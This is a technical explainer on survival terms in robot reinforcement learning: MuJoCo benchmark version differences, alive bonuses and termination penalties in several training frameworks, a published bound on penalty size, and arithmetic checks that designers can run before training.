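According to the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page, versions 2 and 3 of the environments give identical results with default settings. Their results are comparable with version 4's for every robot except Ant and Humanoid. Versions 4 and 5 give different results, except on HalfCheetah, which behaves identically in both. This is consistent with the table, which lists no change to HalfCheetah.

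### One bonus too many

Before version 5, the environments mistakenly gave the alive bonus on the step where the robot fell, which added one point per fall, or five in Humanoid. One extra point is too small to notice in a published Hopper score of several thousand.

Its effect on incentives is also small. Giving the bonus on the falling step is the same as letting the robot fall one step later, or 0.008 seconds in Hopper. The lunging hopper from earlier, which falls after 80 steps, gained about 0.45 points from the mistake at γ = 0.99, so the steady hopper led by 6.3 points instead of 6.7. The correction can change which behaviour is best only if the best two were already within 1 point of each other.

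The Farama Foundation nevertheless reports that the correction led to faster learning. Its announcement gives no figure and refers readers to a GitHub discussion for the measurements. If the gain is sizeable, it must come from the learning process, because the correction hardly changed the incentives. A new network's value estimates may start near zero. The step on which a slow robot falls is now worth about zero too, so those estimates would already be roughly right for falls, and the network would only have to learn that staying up is better. This is a guess, but comparing Hopper-v4 with Hopper-v5 would be a good way to test it. The Farama Foundation says every other change to Hopper in version 5 concerns configuration and logging, so the comparison would come close to isolating the effect of the bonus.

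### The penalty that read zero

Ant and Humanoid lose reward for hard contact with the ground. In the GitHub report *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, pratikac wrote that the 84 contact-force values in Ant's 111-number observation were always zero, even though the robot was touching the floor. Another user found the same fault in Humanoid. The fault appeared with MuJoCo 2.0, so two researchers who both reported results on "Ant-v2" could have trained on different observations and rewards.

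One participant asked whether readers could still trust published results. Another answered that comparing papers across simulator versions was pointless, but that comparing methods on the same version was as valid as any other comparison. The remaining worry was that one algorithm might beat another on one version and lose to it on the other. The maintainers responded by making Gym's robot tasks require the older simulator.

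In Ant, the missing penalty could change a ranking only between algorithms that were nearly tied. According to the Farama Foundation, version 5 limits each of 78 force readings to the range from −1 to 1, squares them, adds them up and multiplies the sum by 0.0005. The penalty therefore can't exceed 0.039 per step, or 39 points over a full episode, while Ant's reward threshold is 6,000.

The observations changed much more. In versions 2 and 3 of Ant, the agent received 111 numbers, of which 84 were useless if the wrong simulator was installed. By default, version 4 gives it only the 27 that describe positions and velocities. Version 5 gives it 105, most of them contact forces. An algorithm that handles many uninformative inputs badly would be at a disadvantage in some versions but not others.

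The maintainers turned contact forces off by default in version 4 of Ant, partly because of a faulty experiment. They had compared training with and without contact forces and concluded that the forces made performance worse. Lightrun's *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*, a copy of the GitHub discussion, records the objection that the runs with forces also included the contact penalty in their reward, so the two sets of scores were on different scales. A maintainer agreed in December 2022 that the justification had been wrong, apologised and promised to repeat the experiment. If the penalty had the same limits then, it could explain at most 39 points of any difference in score, and a larger gap would have to reflect a real difference in learning.

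### What a reported return hides

A Hopper score is a sum of two very different quantities. Ignoring the small effort penalty,

return = steps upright + 125 × metres travelled

The 125 points per metre is 1 divided by the step length of 0.008 seconds. Ant and HalfCheetah have steps of 0.05 seconds, so they earn 20 points per metre. The table shows what a score of 6,000 over a full episode implies for each robot. The distances are minimums, because a robot must travel further to offset effort and contact penalties.

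| Robot | Score for standing still | Points per metre | Distance at a score of 6,000 | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,000 | 125 | 40 m | 5 m/s |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 125 | 40 m | 5 m/s |
| Ant | 1,000 | 20 | 250 m | 5 m/s |
| Humanoid | 5,000 | 83 | 12 m | 0.8 m/s |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 20 | 300 m | 6 m/s |

Percentages are misleading for the same reason. If one algorithm scores 5,500 on Humanoid and another 6,000, the second score is 9% higher, but the robot has travelled about twice as far, 12 metres against 6. On HalfCheetah, a score 9% higher means about 9% more distance. A paper that averages percentage gains over several robots therefore gives the least weight to progress on Humanoid, where the bonus is largest.

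A cautious policy and a fast one can also earn the same return. A hopper that moves at 1 metre per second for the whole episode scores 2,000, as does one that moves at 4 metres per second and falls after 400 steps. The difference would matter to a roboticist, and readers can see it if they also know how long the episodes lasted.

Averages over random seeds are also ambiguous. If half the runs end with a hopper that stands still and half with one that reaches the threshold, the average is 2,400. An algorithm that reliably hops at a moderate pace could have the same average. Reporting the spread between runs helps, but the distance travelled makes a motionless hopper easier to spot.

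On every step, Hopper-v5 returns the alive bonus, the forward reward and the effort penalty separately as well as the total reward, so collecting them takes no extra work. A results table could give the average distance and episode length next to the return. Readers could then tell whether an improvement came from hopping faster or from falling less. The return alone is still the right figure for comparison with older papers.

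DeepMind's scores don't include a constant alive bonus, but they are ambiguous in another way. A hopper with 500 points may have hopped perfectly for half the episode or earned half the maximum reward throughout.

### Which versions are in use now

Papers from 2025 and 2026 probably use a mixture of versions, judging by the software, though there seems to be no published count. The Farama Foundation recommends version 5 and keeps version 4 for reproducing earlier work. In June 2025, Gymnasium 1.2.0 moved versions 2 and 3 into a separate package because they depend on an outdated simulator interface that was holding back support for newer versions of Python. New projects therefore start with version 4 or 5 unless researchers seek out an older one. The foundation's multi-agent variants of the tasks had already switched from version 4 to version 5, according to the *Release Notes* for its robotics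 package.

Some comparisons still mix versions. Weights & Biases' *CrossQ- SBX Perf Report* plots CrossQ on HalfCheetah-v4 against SAC on HalfCheetah-v3. According to the foundation's guidance, this is harmless because HalfCheetah results carry over between those versions, but the same plot for Ant would compare agents with different observations. The report also uses a discount factor of 0.98 for its Bullet robots. At 0.98, an alive bonus of 1 is equivalent to a termination penalty of 50, compared with 100 at 0.99. Comparing its results with Bullet scores trained at 0.99 would therefore mix differences in incentives with differences between algorithms.

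Some libraries don't show a version number. MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant* credits Gymnasium for its Ant, but leaves out contact forces by default, as version 4 does. EnvPool, by contrast, keeps a separate Ant-v3 with the old 111-number observation.

Researchers also still use both suites. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's comparison, published at a major machine-learning conference in 2025, covers Gym and DeepMind tasks. The latest benchmarks in the *Changelog* of SLM Lab, an open-source training library, test PPO on 54 tasks from MuJoCo Playground, a Google DeepMind collection for graphics processors. Of these, 25 are versions of DeepMind Control tasks.

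## How are survival terms set and checked in current robot training?

Benchmarks come with an alive bonus and a fall rule, but researchers who train a real robot write their own reward, often with ten or so terms, and have to make sure themselves that falling never gives a higher return than staying upright. The four main ways to do this are to add an alive bonus, penalize termination, set any negative total reward to zero, or multiply the task reward by a positive factor that shrinks as the penalties grow.

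### Four devices on one robot

The table shows the reward per step for four behaviours of a hypothetical robot that earns up to 1.5 points per step for following a speed command and loses points for effort and jerky movement. In the last column, the task reward is multiplied by e^(−penalties).

| Behaviour | Task reward | Penalties | Plain sum | Sum plus a bonus of 2 | Sum clipped at zero | Multiplied |
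|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrashing wildly | 0.3 | 4.0 | −3.7 | −1.7 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Thrashing gently | 0.3 | 2.0 | −1.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.041 |
| Standing still | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Walking | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 |

A robot receives no further reward after it falls, so under the plain sum, a robot that can only thrash scores higher by falling. The alive bonus of 2 makes continuing better than falling when the thrashing is gentle, but not when it is wild. It also raises the reward for standing still from 50% to 83% of the reward for walking.

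A terminal penalty does not change the per-step rewards. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 200 is equivalent to the bonus of 2 per step, so it gives a policy early in training the same incentive to avoid falling.

Clipping the total reward at zero removes the incentive to fall, because no step can earn less than a fall does. But gentle and violent thrashing then both earn zero, so the algorithm gets no signal that gentle thrashing is an improvement. It can't learn anything until it happens to reach a step with a positive total, and until then staying up and falling are worth the same.

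Clipping also favours uneven movement. A gait that gains 1.4 on one step and loses 1.4 on the next averages zero, but its clipped average is 0.7, more than standing still earns. If a designer also uses a terminal penalty, the code must add it after the clip, or the clip erases it.

Multiplication keeps every reward positive and still gives gentle thrashing a very slightly higher reward than wild thrashing. But the penalties have less effect when the task reward is low. An extra penalty of 1 lowers the walking robot's reward by 0.59 points per step and the gently thrashing robot's by only 0.03. A robot that earns no task reward loses nothing by moving roughly.

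### Survival terms in current training code

Isaac Lab is an open-source framework for training simulated robots on graphics processors. Its *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* contains ready-made functions for the alive bonus and the termination penalty, and designers choose the weights. The bonus function returns 1 on every step without a termination, so the robot gets no bonus on the step when it falls, as in Hopper-v5. The basic penalty function returns 1 when an episode terminates, but not when it times out.

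A third function penalizes only chosen kinds of termination. A robot that breaks two rules on the same step receives two penalties, which can double the amount that the designer tuned for a single fall. If the robot falls on exactly the step when time runs out, it receives no penalty, but this is too rare to matter much.

mjlab's *Rewards* documents the same two basic terms for a framework built on MuJoCo, and describes a default setting that multiplies every term by the duration of a step. A weight of 1 therefore pays 0.02 per step at 50 steps per second and 0.005 at 200, so that an episode's total stays the same at either rate. This works for an alive bonus, which the robot collects on every step. A terminal penalty arrives only once, so a weight of −200 becomes −4 at 50 steps per second and −1 at 200. Suppose a designer moves from 50 to 200 steps and raises γ from 0.99 to 0.9975, so that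 the agent looks equally many seconds ahead. The bonus keeps its strength, and the penalty loses three quarters of its own.

The reward that Rudin and colleagues used for the four-legged ANYmal has nine terms, none of which concerns survival. An episode ends if the robot's base touches something. Following the command perfectly earns 1.5 in the units of their weights, and one penalty is four times the square of the body's vertical speed. Bouncing at about 0.61 metres per second therefore cancels the full reward for following the command, before any other penalties. An untrained robot could easily have a negative total, and without a further safeguard it would raise that total by crashing and ending the episode early.

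The paper doesn't mention a safeguard against a robot increasing its return by ending an episode early, but LeggedGym-Ex, a framework derived from its code, has one. Its *Developing Custom Reward Functions* shows negative total rewards clipped to zero, and its *legged robot config* lists the clip as on by default and the terminal penalty as zero. The documentation describes the clip only as "Whether to only use positive rewards" and doesn't explain its purpose, but with no terminal penalty, the clip is what keeps a clumsy robot from benefiting when an episode ends early.

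Settings for two-legged robots usually include an explicit survival term, but its size varies widely. The first two examples below come from users' copies of the original configuration files, so the current files may differ. *Parameter Tuning Guide* gives the G1 humanoid settings from Unitree RL Lab, the Chinese manufacturer Unitree's library for training its robots. Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정* reproduces Isaac Lab's settings for the larger H1. The third example is *HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which trained two models of Boston Dynamics' Atlas and the G1 to follow speed commands while moving like people recorded by motion capture.

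The table uses the listed weights, before any multiplication by the step duration, and assumes γ = 0.99. The last column gives the average loss per step, from all terms except survival, at which falling becomes the better choice.

| Settings | Perfect command-following, per step | Survival term | Equivalent one-off fine | Loss per step at which falling pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin and colleagues, ANYmal, without clipping | 1.5 | none | 0 | above 0 |
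| *Parameter Tuning Guide*, G1 | 1.5 | bonus of 0.15 | 15 | above 0.15 |
| Modulabs, H1 | 2 | terminal penalty of 200 | 200 | above 2 |
| Zhang, Kang and colleagues, Atlas and G1 | 10 | bonus of 30 | 3,000 | above 30 |

The survival term is a tenth as large as the reward for following commands in one G1 configuration and three times as large in the other. The configurations use different penalties, so neither value is necessarily wrong. But a designer who copies a survival term's weight from one project to another without the rest of the reward could be off by a factor of 30.

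### What a bonus of 30 does

Zhang, Kang and colleagues say their survival reward discourages the robot from ending episodes early and "ensures a positive total reward offset". They first train a *teacher* policy to copy recorded motions, then train a second policy to imitate the teacher without seeing the recordings, and finally have the second policy practise following a wider range of commands.

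The bonus makes a positive total likely but doesn't guarantee it. While the robot copies a motion, the reward subtracts its squared tracking errors, so it has no lower limit. Each joint's error is divided by how much that joint varies in the recording, or by 0.2 if that is larger. If this scaled error were 2 for all 29 joints of the G1, the joint term would be about −57. Perfect tracking of the torso would add 15, foot clearance at most 6 and survival 30, leaving a total of about −6 before the penalties for effort and jerky movement.

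A robot that stayed in that condition would gain by falling. It probably wouldn't stay there long, because each episode starts from a recorded pose and, early in training, a simulated force partly holds the torso up and moves it along the recorded path. The paper reports no deliberate falls.

The other risk is that the robot stands still. In the final stage, it earns up to 5 points per step for matching the commanded velocity and up to 5 for matching the turn rate. If the command is to walk straight ahead at 1 metre per second, a motionless robot gets 0.09 for velocity, the full 5 for not turning and 30 for survival, or 35.1 points per step out of a possible 40. A robot learning to walk from scratch could gain only about 5 more points per step by walking, and would risk losing far more by falling. This robot has already learned to walk from the teacher when the stage begins, so it avoids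 a long period of falling.

For comparison, Zhang, Kang and colleagues trained a policy to copy the motions directly, without a teacher. On sidesteps it took a few steps and then settled into a near-standing posture, which they attribute to the difficulty of reconstructing a whole motion from limited observations. A large bonus for staying up would also encourage this behavior, but they didn't vary the bonus's size, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

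The bonus also determines how much reward the robot loses when an episode ends for a reason other than a fall. Episodes end when the torso drops below half a metre, when the feet touch each other, or when a contact force exceeds a limit, which is 6,000 newtons for the G1 and 12,000 for Atlas. A robot that brushes one foot against the other therefore loses the same 3,000 points of future survival reward as one that falls.

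### How large must a penalty be?

The condition derived earlier compares falling now with losing a fixed amount on every step, so it leaves out robots that gain reward from a risky movement for a while and fall later. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) proved a bound that covers this case.

They assume that every reward lies between r_min and r_max and that the outcome of an action is certain. They also assume that once a fall has become unavoidable, it happens within H steps. After the fall, the robot enters an absorbing state that charges it C on every step for ever. The most tempting route to a fall earns r_max for H steps and pays C from then on, which has the value

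[r_max(1 − γ^H) − γ^H C]/(1 − γ)

The least rewarding safe route earns r_min for ever, or r_min/(1 − γ). The safe route is better whenever

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

If the penalty is above this level, the best policy never takes an action that leads to an unavoidable fall. Their code applies C as a single penalty of C/(1 − γ).

Suppose a hopper without an alive bonus earns between −1 and 4 points per step, with γ = 0.99.

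| Steps between the point of no return and the fall (H) | Simulated time in Hopper | Required C | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 1.00 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.08 s | 1.53 | 153 |
| 40 | 0.32 s | 3.47 | 347 |
| 100 | 0.8 s | 9.66 | 966 |

At H = 0, the bound reduces to the earlier condition, in which a loss of 1 per step requires a penalty above 100. The required penalty grows quickly with H because discounting shrinks later penalties, while the reward for the risky movement is immediate.

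An alive bonus of b raises both r_min and r_max by b, which lowers the required penalty C by b. A bonus could therefore replace the penalty, but at H = 10 it would have to exceed 1.53. Hopper's bonus of 1 is too small, so the bound doesn't rule out that the best policy dives.

Thomas and colleagues built the penalty into MBPO, the algorithm that trains mostly on predicted steps. After each episode, their version estimates r_min and r_max from the data and recalculates C. They removed the alive bonus from Hopper, Ant and Humanoid so that the reward would not "implicitly encode the safety objective", and added a version of HalfCheetah in which the episode ends when the head touches the ground. Over five runs per task, their algorithm matched or beat four safety methods that don't learn a model, with far fewer falls.

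The predictions are 10 steps long, which worked slightly better than 5. In Hopper, 10 steps last 0.08 seconds, and a body in free fall drops only about 3 centimetres in that time. After a bad push-off, a fall probably becomes unavoidable more than 10 steps before it happens, so the guarantee may not apply. The improvement in practice suggests that a penalty can help even when it falls well short of the proof's conditions.

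The bound is also far stricter than most robots need. It compares the best possible route that ends in a fall with the worst possible safe one, but a robot that avoids a fall normally earns a decent reward afterward. When Thomas and colleagues fixed the penalty C by hand at larger values, the robots fell much less often but learned more slowly.

The bound is still useful for judging the current weights. If the other terms in HuMBLE's final stage always total between −10 and 10 per step, a survival bonus of 30 meets the bound as long as an unavoidable fall takes no more than 68 steps, or about 1.4 seconds at the robot's 50 steps per second. Most falls are no longer than that. So although the bonus looks excessive next to the reward for walking, it is about the size that a worst-case guarantee would require.

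The H1's penalty of 200 equals a C of 2. If its other reward terms range from −1 to 2, the penalty meets the bound for falls that take up to 28 steps. If they can go as low as −2, it fails to meet the bound even for a one-step fall. A researcher would therefore have to measure how low these terms go during training to know whether the penalty meets the bound.

All of this assumes that an action has a certain outcome, while robot training usually adds random pushes and sensor noise. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension in an appendix, which they didn't test. It calls an action irrecoverable if the risk of an eventual fall is at least p whatever the robot does next, and it assumes that such a fall comes within H steps with a probability of at least q. The penalty then has to satisfy

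C × (qγ^H − p) > r_max(1 − qγ^H) − (1 − p)r_min

Because q can't be larger than p, the bracket on the left is negative, so if r_max is positive, no penalty satisfies the condition, however large. For example, if p is 10%, the rule must separate an action with a 9.9% risk from one with a 10% risk, but any penalty for falling reduces their expected returns by almost the same amount. When outcomes are random, a penalty can discourage risk but can't enforce a sharp limit on it.

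### Checks to run before training

A designer can find most of these problems with a calculator. The basic check is to compare the discounted returns of falling immediately, standing still and doing the task, using the same γ as the algorithm. Doing the task should have the highest return and falling the lowest, with standing still clearly in between.

The next table applies this to the four sets of weights. The command is to walk straight ahead at 1 metre per second, and γ is 0.99. The figures leave out all penalties for effort and rough movement, and assume that the velocity reward falls off equally steeply with error in every case, as it does for ANYmal and in HuMBLE. The last column shows how long a robot must follow the command perfectly before falling to earn more than a robot that never moves.

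| Settings | Falling at once | Standing still | Following the command | Steps of walking needed to beat standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal, Rudin and colleagues | 0 | 52 | 150 | 43 |
| G1, *Parameter Tuning Guide* | 0 | 67 | 165 | 52 |
| H1, Modulabs | −200 | 102 | 200 | 140 |
| Atlas and G1, Zhang, Kang and colleagues | 0 | 3,509 | 4,000 | 209 |

All four sets of weights rank the behaviours correctly, with the intended one scoring highest. The last column is a better guide to whether an untrained robot will learn that behaviour. With the ANYmal weights, a robot that dashes for 43 steps (0.9 seconds) and then crashes outscores a motionless one, which encourages movement early in training. With HuMBLE's weights, it has to last 209 steps (4.2 seconds). A survival term of that size suits a robot that can already walk or that trains with some other help.

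The same column also includes the opposite warning, that a small number makes a robot more likely to settle for running fast and falling instead of learning to stay up.

The figures should then include the penalties. The figures for standing are easy to measure by holding the robot in its neutral posture in the simulator for a few seconds, and those for falling by switching off its motors. The penalties for walking are harder to know in advance, but an existing controller or a recorded motion can give an estimate. If the walking penalties exceeded 0.98 per step with the ANYmal weights, walking would earn less reward than standing still.

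The untrained policy needs a separate check because it might learn to fall. The designer can run it for a few thousand steps and average the total reward per step, excluding the survival term. If the average loss is larger than the alive bonus plus (1 − γ) times the terminal penalty, ending the episode gives a higher return than continuing with the same behavior. If the code clips the total reward, the designer can instead measure the share of steps that the clip sets to zero. If that share is close to 100%, the robot will get almost no signal at the start, and smaller penalties early in training would help.

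The designer should repeat these sums after any change to γ, the number of steps per second or the scaling by step duration, even if no weight in the file changes. For example, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.998 cuts the H1's terminal penalty to a fifth of its strength.
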